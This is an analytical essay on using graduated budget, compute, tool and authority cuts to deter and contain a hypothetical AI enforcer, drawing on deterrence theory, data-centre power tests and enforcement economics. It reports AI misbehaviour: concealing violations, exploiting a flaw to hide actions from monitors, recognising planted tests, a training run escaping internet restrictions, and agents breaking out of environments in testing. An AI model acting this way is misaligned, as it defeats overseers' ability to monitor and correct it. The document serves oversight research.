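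Total defunding would deter offences worth up to 80 if the enforcer were certain that humans would carry it out. If the enforcer put the chance at one in ten, the threat would deter only offences worth up to 8. Total defunding deters as much as the 33-unit cut only if the enforcer thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that humans will carry it out. The enforcer might believe this of funders with a reputation for acting out of anger or principle.

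The figure of 33 is a maximum, and funders will often do better to threaten a smaller cut. Schelling pointed out that the threatener loses nothing when a threat succeeds, but that a threat may fail for reasons the threatener cannot foresee, such as a garbled message or a mistake about what the other side wants. If an offence is worth just under 8 to the enforcer, a cut of 10 units is enough to deter it, and humans lose 0.9 instead of 5 if they have to carry it out.

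The example makes some large simplifications, such as covering only one period. If a one-period cut improved the enforcer's conduct for three periods, the better conduct would be worth 15, and the largest credible cut would rise to about 55 units.

It also leaves out the money humans save by supplying less computing power. Sensible funders would have stopped adding to the budget when one more unit cost as much as the extra protection was worth. At 100 units, that amount is about 0.07. If they save that much on every unit they cut, the largest credible cut becomes about 42 units.

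The least realistic simplification is that better conduct is worth 5 after a partial cut of any size. A cut too small to change the enforcer's mind brings no better conduct, so humans have no reason to make it. Deterring an offence worth 30 to the enforcer would take a cut of more than 37 units, which is above the ceiling of 33, so under these assumptions no single cut could both deter that offence and be believed.

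The largest credible cut also shrinks if earlier cuts stay in place. Suppose funders cut 33 units and the enforcer offends again. Each remaining unit protects people more than each lost unit did, so the largest credible second cut is only about 14 units, and the third about 9. Funders who want penalties to grow with each offence should start well below the largest credible cut. Cuts of 5, 15 and 30 units would all be credible if funders restored the full budget before each new one.

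### Dividing by chance or by time

A funder that can only cut off all funding can still make its threat smaller by leaving part of it to chance. Schelling imagined someone who has a grenade but would rather threaten tear gas. That person can announce a small probability that the grenade will go off. Funders could similarly announce that each offence carries a 5% chance of total defunding. *The strategy of limited retaliation* (1990), a chapter in a book on nuclear deterrence, distinguishes this approach, called brinkmanship, from limited retaliation. Options in brinkmanship differ in how likely they are to cause the same catastrophe, while options in limited retaliation differ in how much harm they inflict. After a limited punishment, the other side still has something to lose, so it may restrain itself.

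Funders who can cut the budget directly should prefer that to threatening a chance of total defunding. Schelling noted that lowering the probability of a punishment shrinks both sides' expected losses in the same proportion, while making the punishment smaller can shrink them in different proportions. In the worked example, a 5% chance of total defunding makes humans lose 4.9 on average and the enforcer lose 5. A direct cut of 33 units causes humans about the same loss but takes more than six times as much from the enforcer.

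The lottery is also harder to carry out. If the draw goes against the enforcer, its funders face the full loss of 98.2 and would rather ignore the result. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, explains that whoever makes such a threat must arrange beforehand to lose control over the outcome while still controlling its probability. Funders would need an automatic cutoff that nobody could stop, even if it resulted from a mistaken audit or planted evidence.

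The small risks also add up. If each offence carries a 5% chance of total defunding, the chance that the enforcer has lost its whole budget after twenty offences is about 64%. *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* models a similar trade-off in bargaining. When each failure to agree may set off a crisis, the two parties are more likely to reach a deal, but a crisis also becomes more likely. If the parties are badly deadlocked, the threats leave them worse off overall.

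Funders could instead divide total defunding by time, switching the enforcer off for a few days. Humans can repeat such a shutdown, so Shavell and Spier's result does not apply to it. But switching the enforcer off for 18 days takes about 5% of its yearly budget and about 5% of the year's protection, so humans still lose almost as much as the enforcer does, just as in the lottery. Humans could lose even more, because rule-breaking AI systems might save their worst offences for those 18 days. A shallow cut that lasts all year deters an enforcer with the curve in the example far more, for the same loss to humans.

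### Where division fails

A direct cut has this advantage only because the last units of the budget add so little protection. Suppose instead that every unit protects people equally, so that V(x) = 0.98x. The full budget is still worth 98 to humans, but cutting 5 units now lowers that value by 4.9, and the largest credible cut is about 5 units. With the same 80% chance of detection, it deters only offences worth up to about 4. Dividing the threat still makes part of it believable, but that part is too small to deter much.

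An enforcer with a tight budget would be close to this case even if its protection followed the original curve. If its budget starts at 50 units instead of 100, the largest credible cut falls from 33 units to about 8. Funders who trim an enforcer's budget to save money therefore also lose much of their ability to discipline it.

Enforcement may also collapse below a certain budget. For example, an enforcer may have to check every payment between AI agents before it goes through. If payments arrive faster than it can check them, the backlog grows without limit, and people have to let payments through unchecked or stop them altogether. Suppose this happens when the budget falls below 80 units. Humans would lose about 2.2 from a cut of 20, so the threat of that cut remains credible and deters offences worth up to 16. They would lose nearly all their protection from a cut of 21, so the enforcer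 has no more reason to believe that threat than a threat of total defunding.

Funders will rarely know exactly where such a threshold lies, and this uncertainty makes threats of even modest cuts harder to believe. On the original curve, a cut of 15 units costs 1.5. If it also had a 5% chance of causing a collapse, its expected cost would be about 6.3, more than the 5 that better conduct is worth. Funders could reduce this uncertainty by testing the enforcer on a smaller budget before they needed to punish it.

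Small cuts may also tempt funders to punish more often. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modelled states that inflict limited damage to make their threats of further punishment more credible. The results suggest that states prefer relatively small, less destructive options, and that having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. The stakes are far lower with an AI enforcer, but funders who would never switch it off might readily cut 10 units and lose 0.9 in protection. Ten such cuts, with the budget restored each time, would reduce protection by about 9 in total. The funders can stop if the first cut works, but if the enforcer's conduct doesn't improve after any of the ten, they will have given up nearly twice as much protection as they would have with a single 33-unit cut.

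## What can be cut, and whom each cut hurts

The worked example treated an enforcer's budget as 100 identical units. In practice, funders would have to cut something specific, such as computing time, electricity, the number of running copies, access to tools and networks, or the areas in which the enforcer may act. These cuts differ in how finely funders can adjust them, how soon funders can reverse them, and who goes unprotected while they last.

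### Computing time and electricity

Computing time is probably the easiest to cut in small steps. A provider can lower a quota of tokens per minute by any percentage, and raise it again, by changing a setting, which takes seconds. The change can still be delayed if it depends on a person. METR had to ask OpenAI several times for a higher limit before it got one.

Engineers have measured cuts in electricity more carefully, because power companies want data centres to use less when demand peaks. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of software for this purpose on 256 graphics processors in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days in May 2025, the software lowered the cluster's power use by 25% over 15 minutes, held it there for three hours and then raised it gradually. In a re-enactment of a Californian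 power emergency, it cut power use by 15% and later by a further 10%. Funders might similarly make a further cut after a second offence.

The researchers sorted the jobs into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier could not lose any speed, and jobs in the other three could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. In all 33 experiments, every job stayed within its tier's slowdown limit. The software could lower the power limit on each processor, pause a job, or give a job fewer processors. Lowering the power limit reduced electricity use almost at once and slowed many jobs only slightly, unless the limit was very low. A 25% cut in electricity can therefore remove much less than 25% of the work, so funders who impose one might penalize an enforcer less than they intended.

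Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested faster cuts in London on 96 newer processors. They cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds and by 40% in about a minute. They also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours while the most important jobs continued at nearly full speed. Emerald AI, which makes the software, employs most of the researchers on both papers, and both clusters were small. But the individual controls are standard, and there is little reason to doubt that operators can cut power this quickly.

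Whether an enforcer could safely take such a cut depends on how much of its work can wait. The Phoenix software slowed or paused jobs that could wait, but not real-time jobs, in which a model answers requests as they arrive. For an enforcer, checking payments before they go through is real-time work, but rereading last month's logs can wait. Funders who assigned each task to a tier beforehand could cut the log reviews and leave the payment checks intact. Otherwise the enforcer, or whoever schedules its work, would decide which protection to drop.

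Funders would also need to cut every site at once. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues moved 10% of live requests from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois when the Virginia grid was under strain. An enforcer with spare processors in a second data centre could likewise keep running after losing power in the first.

### Copies, tools and areas of authority

When funders cut the number of running copies, the smallest possible cut is one copy, which is half a percent of a fleet of 200 but a quarter of a fleet of four. Stopping a copy takes seconds if the operator has a service like OpenAI's Control Room, but restoring it takes longer if nobody saved its work. The Phoenix software had training jobs save their progress before it paused them, and an enforcer copy halfway through an investigation would need to do the same.

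Funders can cut access to tools and networks by withdrawing individual permissions rather than a percentage. OpenAI did this to its own models in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume, giving priority to safety research.

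OpenAI also limited some of its training. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

After a model in training reached the live internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. The company had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Funders who plan to cut an enforcer's access should therefore rehearse cutting it off as well as raising the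 alarm.

OpenAI restored the computing power for training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access when training resumed. OpenAI could not have restored everything within minutes, because it first had to find out whether its research environments were secure. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of these environments, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet.

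OpenAI imposed these restrictions as precautions, and nothing suggests that it meant them as punishment. They are good evidence that an operator can cut one part of a budget and leave the rest, but they provide no evidence of how a model responds to the loss.

An enforcer's authority covers which systems it may inspect and what it may do to them. If an enforcer has wrongly shut down harmless agents, funders could let it keep flagging suspicious ones but require a person to approve each shutdown. They could also take away one area, such as hospitals or financial trading, and leave the others. Funders can change these permissions quickly, but finding another enforcer that knows the area may take months.

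The choice between these cuts also decides who bears the loss. Suppose hospitals account for 5% of an enforcer's work. A 5% cut in computing time, spread evenly, leaves everyone slightly less protected. Removing the enforcer's authority over hospitals may save the same amount, but it leaves the hospitals unprotected until someone else takes over. They could reasonably object to losing protection over an offence that had nothing to do with them. Cutting authority makes more sense when the offence happened in the area being cut, because the people there were already getting poor protection. If the enforcer had been covering up for trading agents, its funders could transfer authority over trading to a rival and leave the hospitals' protection unchanged.

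### What a small cut costs in protection

No AI enforcer exists yet, so any estimate of what the last 5% of its budget is worth has to come from similar work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) being monitored. At that rate, a monitor needs about 200 processors to cover 1,000. Cutting its budget by 10% would free 20 processors, or 2% of the number it monitors.

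Humans could avoid weaker protection by slowing the monitored systems by 10% so that the smaller monitor keeps up. The users of those systems would then bear the loss. OpenAI made a similar choice when it delayed training until its monitoring and security were ready.

The protection lost also depends on which part of the monitor is cut. If OpenAI ran fewer of its cheap probes, some activity would go unexamined. With fewer of the expensive AI investigators, it could still look into the most alarming cases, as the curve in the worked example assumes.

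Repeated checks also bring diminishing returns. Suppose one check catches half of all violations, and each further check catches half of those that remain. Two checks catch 75%, three catch 87.5% and four catch about 94%. Dropping the fourth check saves a quarter of the budget and lowers the detection rate by about six percentage points. The drop may be smaller if the same model makes all four checks, because it is likely to miss the same violations each time.

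If investigators don't know which of an agent's transcripts matter, they will on average find about 10% less evidence when they read 10% fewer transcripts.

The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) measured how well AI agents attacked simulated computer networks with different token budgets. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If that relationship holds, an agent with 100 million tokens would do about 2% worse after losing a tenth of them and about 11% worse after losing half. Detecting attacks may follow a different pattern, though.

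For human police, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary estimated in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018) how crime in medium and large American cities responded to changes in police numbers between 1960 and 2010. The elasticity, or the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1% increase in police, was −0.67 for murder, −0.34 for violent crime as a whole and −0.17 for property crime. A city that cut its police by 10% could therefore expect roughly 7% more murders, 3% more violent crime and 2% more property crime.

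These figures are consistent with diminishing returns, though they don't prove them. If the elasticity for violent crime stayed at −0.34 at every force size, a cut from 100 officers to 90 would raise violent crime by about 4%. A cut of the same size from 50 to 40 would add about 10% of the level at 100 officers. But the constant elasticity is an assumption. Chalfin and McCrary studied ordinary yearly changes in police numbers, which are a poor guide to losing a whole force, as Denmark did in 1944.

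They also estimated that an extra dollar spent on police prevented about $1.60 of harm, and concluded that the cities had too few officers. Even when each added dollar prevents less harm than the one before, it can still prevent more than a dollar's worth. If the funders of an AI enforcer had underspent in the same way, they would lose more from a small cut than they saved.

The evidence supports diminishing returns for repeated checks and probably for security work, but not for searching through unsorted material. It also suggests that the curve in the worked example was optimistic. On that curve, a cut of 10 units reduced humans' protection by less than 1%. The reduction would be about 2% based on the token results, and about 10% for unsorted searching. If humans would still accept a loss of 5, the largest credible cut would be about 27 units based on the token results, but only about 5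 if protection fell in proportion to the budget.

### Whether a cut punishes an AI at all

Unlike a police officer, who will almost certainly mind losing pay, an AI enforcer may not mind a budget cut. The cut could still contain the enforcer by leaving it less able to do harm, or select against it if funding decides which versions continue to run. A threatened cut can deter the enforcer only if the enforcer knows about it and wants to avoid it.

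Many AI agents would fail the first of these requirements. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designed rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, with penalties rising from warnings through rate limits and suspension to bans. Johnson points out that agents often keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know that it was punished in the previous round. The system therefore has to enforce the limits itself, and it publishes each agent's standing for agents and their operators to look up. Funders could similarly give an enforcer its disciplinary record at the start of every session. No agent in Johnson's simulation triggered the penalties, so their effect remains untested.

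Making an enforcer want to avoid the cut is harder, even if it has excellent motives. An enforcer that cares only about protecting people might break its rules by reading private messages because it expects to catch more offenders that way. In the worked example, a cut of 33 units took 33 from the enforcer and only 5 from humans, because the enforcer valued every unit for its own sake. This enforcer values computing power only for the protection it provides, so the same cut takes only 5 from it. With an 80% chance of detection, the threat deters offences worth up to 4 to this enforcer, compared with 26 for the one in the worked example. If it believes that reading the messages adds protection worth 6, no credible cut will stop it.

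The threat of a cut deters this enforcer only because the cut would harm humans. Making the enforcer care more about protection would not help, because its reason for breaking the rules would grow as fast as its fear of the cut. Funders would do better to persuade it that reading private messages harms the people it wants to protect, or to remove its access to the messages.

Funders might learn whether an enforcer wants computing power for anything besides protection by offering it extra that it could not use for protection and seeing what it gives up to get it. A capable enforcer could recognize the test and hide its preferences. The preferences of the company that built it are easier to infer, since the company presumably wants to be paid. Johnson's rules require notifying an agent's operator when the penalties become serious, so that the operator can pause and repair the agent. A cut that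 also reduces what funders pay the company may improve the enforcer's conduct even if the enforcer itself doesn't care about the cut.

A cut can contain an enforcer even if nobody minds the loss, but it has to remove something the enforcer needs to commit the offence. Suppose an enforcer examines 1,000 cases a day and conceals ten violations. After a 10% cut in computing power, it might examine 900 and conceal nine. The public is no better off, because nobody examines the other 100 cases. Hiding a violation takes almost no computing power, so a general cut does little to prevent it.

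Narrower restrictions contain an enforcer better than budget cuts do. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list several for AI agents that collude, such as closing their communication channels, removing their shared memory or revoking particular tools. They also describe degrees of exclusion, from confining an agent to low-stakes dealings to suspending it for a fixed period or barring it permanently. For example, if an enforcer had been warning rule-breakers about inspections, an operator could close the channel it used to contact them without reducing its computing power.

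Funders may also want to contain an enforcer before they know whether it has done anything wrong. Johnson's rules quarantine an agent that seems broken, so that its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. The fault becomes an offence only if it goes unrepaired for too long. Separating faults from offences would also be useful for an enforcer that missed violations because of a software bug, since it would learn nothing from a penalty.

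### Moving budget between rival enforcers

To use selection, funders need at least two versions of the enforcer that behave differently, and some way of telling which behaves better.

Suppose two versions of an AI enforcer each start with half of a fixed budget, and at every review funders move 10% of the worse version's budget to the better one. If the same version does worse each time, its share falls to 45% after the first review, 40.5% after the second and about 24% after the seventh (50% × 0.9⁷). Total funding stays the same. If the funders made the same cuts without passing the money on, the total enforcement budget would fall by about 26% after seven reviews.

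Suppose also that the two versions find the same number of violations for the same money, but the worse one conceals 10% of those it finds and the better one 2%. Together they conceal 6% at the start and about 3.9% after seven reviews. Neither version has changed its behaviour, but humans are better protected because more of the work has moved to the version that conceals less.

This makes reallocation less harmful to humans than an ordinary cut, at least when both versions can do the same work. If one specializes in hospitals and the other in banks, moving money from the first to the second leaves hospitals worse protected until the second learns to protect them. Reallocation is also slow. The worse version's share would fall below 5% of the budget only after 22 reviews, or nearly two years of monthly reviews. Moving 30% each time would take seven reviews.

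Larger steps are riskier if the reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they pick the wrong version in three reviews out of ten. After seven reviews with 10% steps, the worse version would still hold about 40% of the budget on average. With more reviews, its average share would approach 30%, the reviewers' error rate, but never fall below it, because mistaken reviews would keep returning money to that version. Larger steps would bring the average close to 30% sooner, but each mistake would change the shares more.

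Reviewers' random mistakes are less dangerous than mistakes that a version of the enforcer can cause. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If one version of an enforcer used a flaw like this to conceal violations, reviewers might see a cleaner record and give it more money. Reallocation would then spread the behaviour that funders wanted to remove, as the simulated market did when it rewarded agents that skipped their working.

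The record also has to follow the right system. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a punished model by 1% and release it under a new name, which would clear its history. Funders could make a modified version earn a fresh start, but they would have to decide how much change makes a new system. Companies already face this choice. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). After the September incident, it also decided never to resume training the model responsible, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI continued with other versions, whose conduct depends partly on how much they share with the ones it stopped.

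Rivalry may give each version a reason to report the other, which could help funders find hidden offences. It also gives a version that wants more computing power a reason to make false accusations. If there are three or more versions, funders could give the money they take from an offender to one that played no part in reporting it. With only two, the accuser always gains, so funders would need independent evidence before moving any money.

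If funders repeatedly move money from the worse version of an enforcer to the better one, they eventually can't threaten to replace the better one quickly. By the time the worse version has less than 5% of the budget, the better one does nearly all the work. Funders could avoid this by setting a minimum share, perhaps 20%, to keep the weaker version ready as a substitute, although some money would then stay with an enforcer they trust less.

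## Setting the size, order and reversal of cuts

Funders who cut any part of an enforcer's budget have to decide how much to take for each offence, how to respond to repeat offences, and when to give the money back. Economists have worked out detailed answers for a similar problem, in which the manager of a dangerous operation can neglect safety unnoticed.

### Shrinking a risky operation step by step

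*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the best contract between such a manager and a principal, who might be an investor, an insurer or society at large. Accidents are rare, but a single one costs far more than the manager owns, so the principal cannot make the manager pay for it. The manager can make accidents less frequent by taking care, but cannot rule them out, and the principal sees the accidents but not the care. The principal can still influence the manager by adjusting future pay and the size of the operation.

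The contract tracks the manager's promised value, W, which is what all their expected future pay is worth to them today. W rises while there are no accidents and falls after each one. How far it must fall depends on what the manager gains from neglect. Suppose the operation has size X, and neglect gains the manager B a year per unit of size but causes Δλ more accidents a year. The manager then gains BX a year from neglect, so they will take care only if each accident lowers W by at least BX/Δλ, or bX, where b = B/Δλ.

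The principal lowers W by exactly that amount. A larger penalty would leave less of the promise to take away after the next accident.

W cannot fall below zero, because the manager has nothing else to lose. To keep the manager careful, the principal therefore needs W to be at least bX before every accident. If an accident leaves W too low for that, the principal shrinks the operation, which reduces what the manager can gain from neglect. Let w be W divided by X just before the accident. Then

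new size = X × min{(w − b)/b, 1},

where "min" means the smaller of the two figures. If w is at least 2b, the operation keeps its size. If w is between b and 2b, the principal shrinks it.

For example, suppose an operation of 100 units has one accident every five years when the manager takes care (λ = 0.2 a year). Neglect adds 0.5 accidents a year and gives the manager a benefit of 0.5 per unit. Then b is 1, and each accident costs the manager 1 per unit. Between accidents, w rises by ρw + λb a year, where ρ, the rate at which the manager discounts future pay, is 10%.

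| Event | Promised value (W) | Size (X) | W per unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 250 | 100 | 2.5 |
| First accident | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Second accident, soon after | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| About 18 months without an accident | 75 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Third accident | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |

The first accident reduces the manager's future pay but leaves the operation at full size. The second comes so soon after the first that the principal halves the operation. If the second had come 16 months or more after the first, w would have recovered to 2 and the principal would not have needed to shrink the operation.

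The principal expands the operation only after a long enough run without accidents. The condition is f(w) − w·f′(w) > c, where w is the value promised to the manager per unit of size, f(w) is the operation's value to the principal per unit of size, f′(w) is how fast that value changes as w rises, and c is the cost of adding a unit. The term w·f′(w) is subtracted because growth spreads the same promise over a larger operation. If the record stays good, the principal later starts paying the manager as well. After accidents, the principal first stops pay, then stops growth, and only then shrinks the operation. The same economists, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008), call downsizing a "last resort" in their slides *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*. They suggest that investment banks could use the model to decide how large a position each trader may hold.

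Under this contract the principal almost never closes the operation outright, but repeated cuts can still shrink it to nothing. This happens if the fastest possible growth rate, γ, is close to zero. If adding capacity is cheap and γ exceeds λ²/(ρ − γ + λ), the operation instead grows without limit. With ρ at 10% and one accident every 20 years (λ = 5%), growth of 2% a year is enough. Funders who cut an enforcer's budget after each offence and never restored it would gradually defund it completely without having decided to.

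### What does not carry over to an enforcer

Biais and his colleagues assume that the principal can shrink the operation at no cost beyond the lost profit from the removed part, and that both sides can bind themselves to the contract permanently. The second assumption removes the problem of credibility. Without a binding contract, the two sides might agree to waive the reduction after an accident, because shrinking a profitable operation hurts the principal too. Funders of an AI enforcer would have the same temptation. In the example, the second accident halves the operation. In the earlier example of an enforcer with 100 units, a cut that deep would have hurt the funders too much to be credible. Funders can borrow the order of penalties from the model, but each cut has to stay below the largest credible cut.

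The manager also wants to be paid, but an AI enforcer receives no salary, so W would have to be the value it places on its future budget. If it doesn't value that budget for its own sake, a fall in W deters it much less.

Shrinking an enforcer works in the model partly because a smaller operation has less to gain from neglect. That may be true of an enforcer that skimps on its checks, since it has fewer checks to skimp on. But an enforcer that hides violations for one favoured company may gain as much with 50 processors as with 100. Cutting its budget would then punish it without reducing its incentive to offend.

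Part of the contract still seems useful. The first loss counts against the manager's good record, and the principal reduces capacity only if losses come close together. Funders could similarly plan to expand an enforcer's budget each year and withhold the increase after a minor offence. Humans would then lose protection they had not yet come to rely on.

### Why a worse offence has to cost more

If funders threaten total defunding for every offence, an enforcer that has hidden one violation has nothing more to lose by deleting the whole archive. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), the economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He used the term marginal deterrence for the extra penalty that gives an offender a reason to stop at the smaller crime.

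Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* traces the case for proportionate punishment to 1516, when More argued that a thief who faces the same punishment for theft as for murder has a reason to kill the witness. An AI enforcer that faces the same budget cut for every offence might have a similar reason to follow a small offence with a large one, for example by disabling an audit that would expose a single falsified log.

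Suppose an enforcer would gain 22 units by hiding one violation and 30 by hiding every violation by the same owner, and that humans catch 80% of these offences. If humans cut its budget by 25 units for either offence, it expects to lose 20 in both cases. It would net 2 on average by hiding one violation and 10 by hiding them all, so it hides them all. If humans instead cut only 5 units for hiding one violation and keep the 25-unit cut for hiding them all, it would net 18 from the smaller offence and still 10 from the larger, so it prefers the smaller one.

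The lower penalty deters fewer small offences. An enforcer that would gain 10 units by hiding one violation would be deterred by a cut of 25 units but not by a cut of 5. Funders have to decide whether they are more worried about frequent small offences or rare large ones. For an AI enforcer, the large ones probably deserve more weight, because some, such as giving its access keys to a rule-breaking system, may be impossible to undo.

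The expected penalty can also rise with the gravity of an offence without larger cuts. Stigler observed that a state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises their chance of being caught. Funders could do the same by keeping extra copies of the most important logs and auditing them more often. In the earlier example, humans caught 80% of offences, and no credible cut could deter an offence worth 30 to the enforcer. If humans caught 95% of such offences, a cut of 32 units would be enough, and that is just small enough to be credible.

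### When a small cut becomes a price

A small penalty may fail to deter an offence and may even encourage it. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were at least ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine without explanation after week 16.

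| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but could not decide between them. Parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Or the 10-shekel fine may have convinced them that the centre would do nothing worse. The contract had never specified a penalty for lateness, so before the fine some may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child.

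Nobody knows whether an AI enforcer could feel that it was abusing a favour, but it could draw conclusions about its funders. If the funders had never announced any penalties and responded to a serious offence by removing 5% of its computing power, it might infer that they were unwilling to go further. Publishing a schedule of penalties in advance avoids this, because the enforcer learns about the 5% cut and the larger ones at the same time.

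The fine was also flat, so a parent's tenth late arrival cost no more than the first. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) recorded each family separately in a follow-up at ten centres, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine, and this time it rose significantly further once the fine ended. The families who had been late most often beforehand increased their lateness the most, so a flat price suits people who want to offend repeatedly.

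Suppose an enforcer gains 10 units each time it hides a violation. With an 80% chance of detection, a cut of 5 units means an average loss of 4, which leaves a net gain of 6 and a reason to continue. If the cut rises to 15 units for a second offence, the expected loss is 12 and the enforcer should stop. To deter the first offence as well, funders would need to start with a cut of more than 12.5 units.

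Funders may have good reasons to start with a smaller cut anyway. Stigler compared sentencing to statistical sampling, because a first offence may be almost an accident and each further one gives a better estimate of how inclined the offender is to break the rules. Funders will rarely know what an enforcer gains by an offence, but if it offends again after a cut of 5 units, they learn that 5 was not enough.

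For funders, the day-care results suggest that a small cut with no threat of further sanctions can be worse than none. They do not show that small penalties usually backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness, and they mention American centres that charge much more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents. When other researchers later asked survey respondents to imagine a day-care fine, the respondents said they would come late less often. The parents in Haifa were also certain that the teacher would notice their lateness, whereas an enforcer would often hope to escape detection.

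### False accusations

Punishing an honest enforcer wastes protection and weakens deterrence. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what people gain by obeying the law. In the example above, a cut of 15 units for a second offence cost the enforcer 12 on average, which outweighed its gain of 10. Suppose humans also impose that cut 20% of the time when the enforcer has behaved. It then loses an average of 3 if it behaves and 12 if it offends. Offending adds only 9 to its average loss, which is less than the gain of 10, so the enforcer again does better by offending.

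Raising the cut to 17 units would restore the difference to just over 10, but an honest enforcer would then lose more each time its funders made a mistake. Correcting the mistakes would be better. Stigler thought the state should in principle reimburse acquitted defendants for their defence costs. Funders could likewise give an enforcer extra computing time to make up for a cut that was overturned on appeal. If they corrected every wrongful cut, an honest enforcer would suffer little more than the delay.

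False findings do more harm when penalties rise with repetition. Suppose funders audit an enforcer every month, count its offences over a year and impose the largest cut after the third. If each audit wrongly finds an offence 10% of the time, an honest enforcer has about an 11% chance of reaching the largest cut within a year. If the error rate is 2%, the chance falls to about one in 650. These figures assume the errors are independent, but a faulty log could produce the same false finding every month, and a rule-breaking AI system trying to weaken the enforcer could plant evidence for several audits at once. Funders should therefore require different evidence for each step, at least some of it from records that neither the accuser nor the enforcer can alter.

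Funders must also choose whether to punish conduct or results. In the model of Biais and his colleagues, the manager always takes care, so every accident is bad luck, but the principal still lowers the promised value after an accident because it cannot see the care. Funders who cut an enforcer's budget whenever an attack got through would be doing the same. They can avoid much of this unfairness by punishing acts that leave a record, such as altering a log. But an enforcer that stopped looking for certain violations might leave no record, and then funders may have only results to judge it by.

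### Publishing a baseline

Funders would repeat the mistake Schelling found in the Marshall Plan scheme of 1950 if they announced a 5% cut and everyone had a different idea of what it was 5% of.

Last year's budget is a poor baseline when the workload changes. Suppose an enforcer needs one processor for every five it monitors, so it has 1,000 to monitor 5,000. If the monitored systems grow to 6,000 processors, its baseline should rise to 1,200. Leaving it with 1,000 would cut its budget by a sixth, whether or not funders called this a penalty. A formula is therefore a more useful baseline than a fixed sum, and anyone should be able to recalculate the baseline from published figures.

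Both enforcers and funders could abuse a formula. An enforcer could exaggerate its workload by raising needless alarms, so funders should base the formula on something the enforcer does not report, such as the electricity bills of the data centres it watches. Funders could set the baseline higher than they meant to pay and then present their planned budget as a penalty cut. An enforcer with a perfect record would soon expose this, because it would never receive the full amount.

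### Giving the budget back

A cut encourages better conduct only if the enforcer can regain what it lost, but funders may grow tempted to keep the savings. To remove that temptation, they could hold the unused money in a separate account and restore the full budget automatically on the review date unless they publish a reason to extend the cut. Setting the money aside would also mean that nobody profits from finding the enforcer guilty.

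A month without a recorded offence is weak evidence of reform, because funders may have missed one. They could test the enforcer by planting violations and checking whether it reports them. An enforcer that hides one violation in ten would have a 12% chance of reporting all of 20 planted cases, but only about a 0.5% chance with 50. If it could recognise planted cases, it would report those and hide the real ones, so the test is reliable only to the extent that planted cases look real.

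An enforcer's budget should be restored before its record is cleared. Humans want the budget back quickly because they are less protected during a cut. But if the record were cleared at the same time, an enforcer could hide one violation a month and receive the lowest penalty every time, which in the example would leave it 6 ahead each month. If the offence stays on its record for a year after the budget returns, the enforcer can get the lowest penalty only once a year.

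Restoring a budget is also different from abolishing the penalties. The Haifa parents did not return to their old habits when the fine was removed, and in the follow-up they came late even more often. If funders suspended the whole schedule of cuts to reward good behaviour, the enforcer might already have learned what they would overlook.

Regulators sometimes start strict and relax later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials enforcing new energy efficiency rules who became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply. Funders could likewise give a new enforcer narrow permissions and widen them as its record grows. They could then withdraw permissions, not only computing power, after a first offence.

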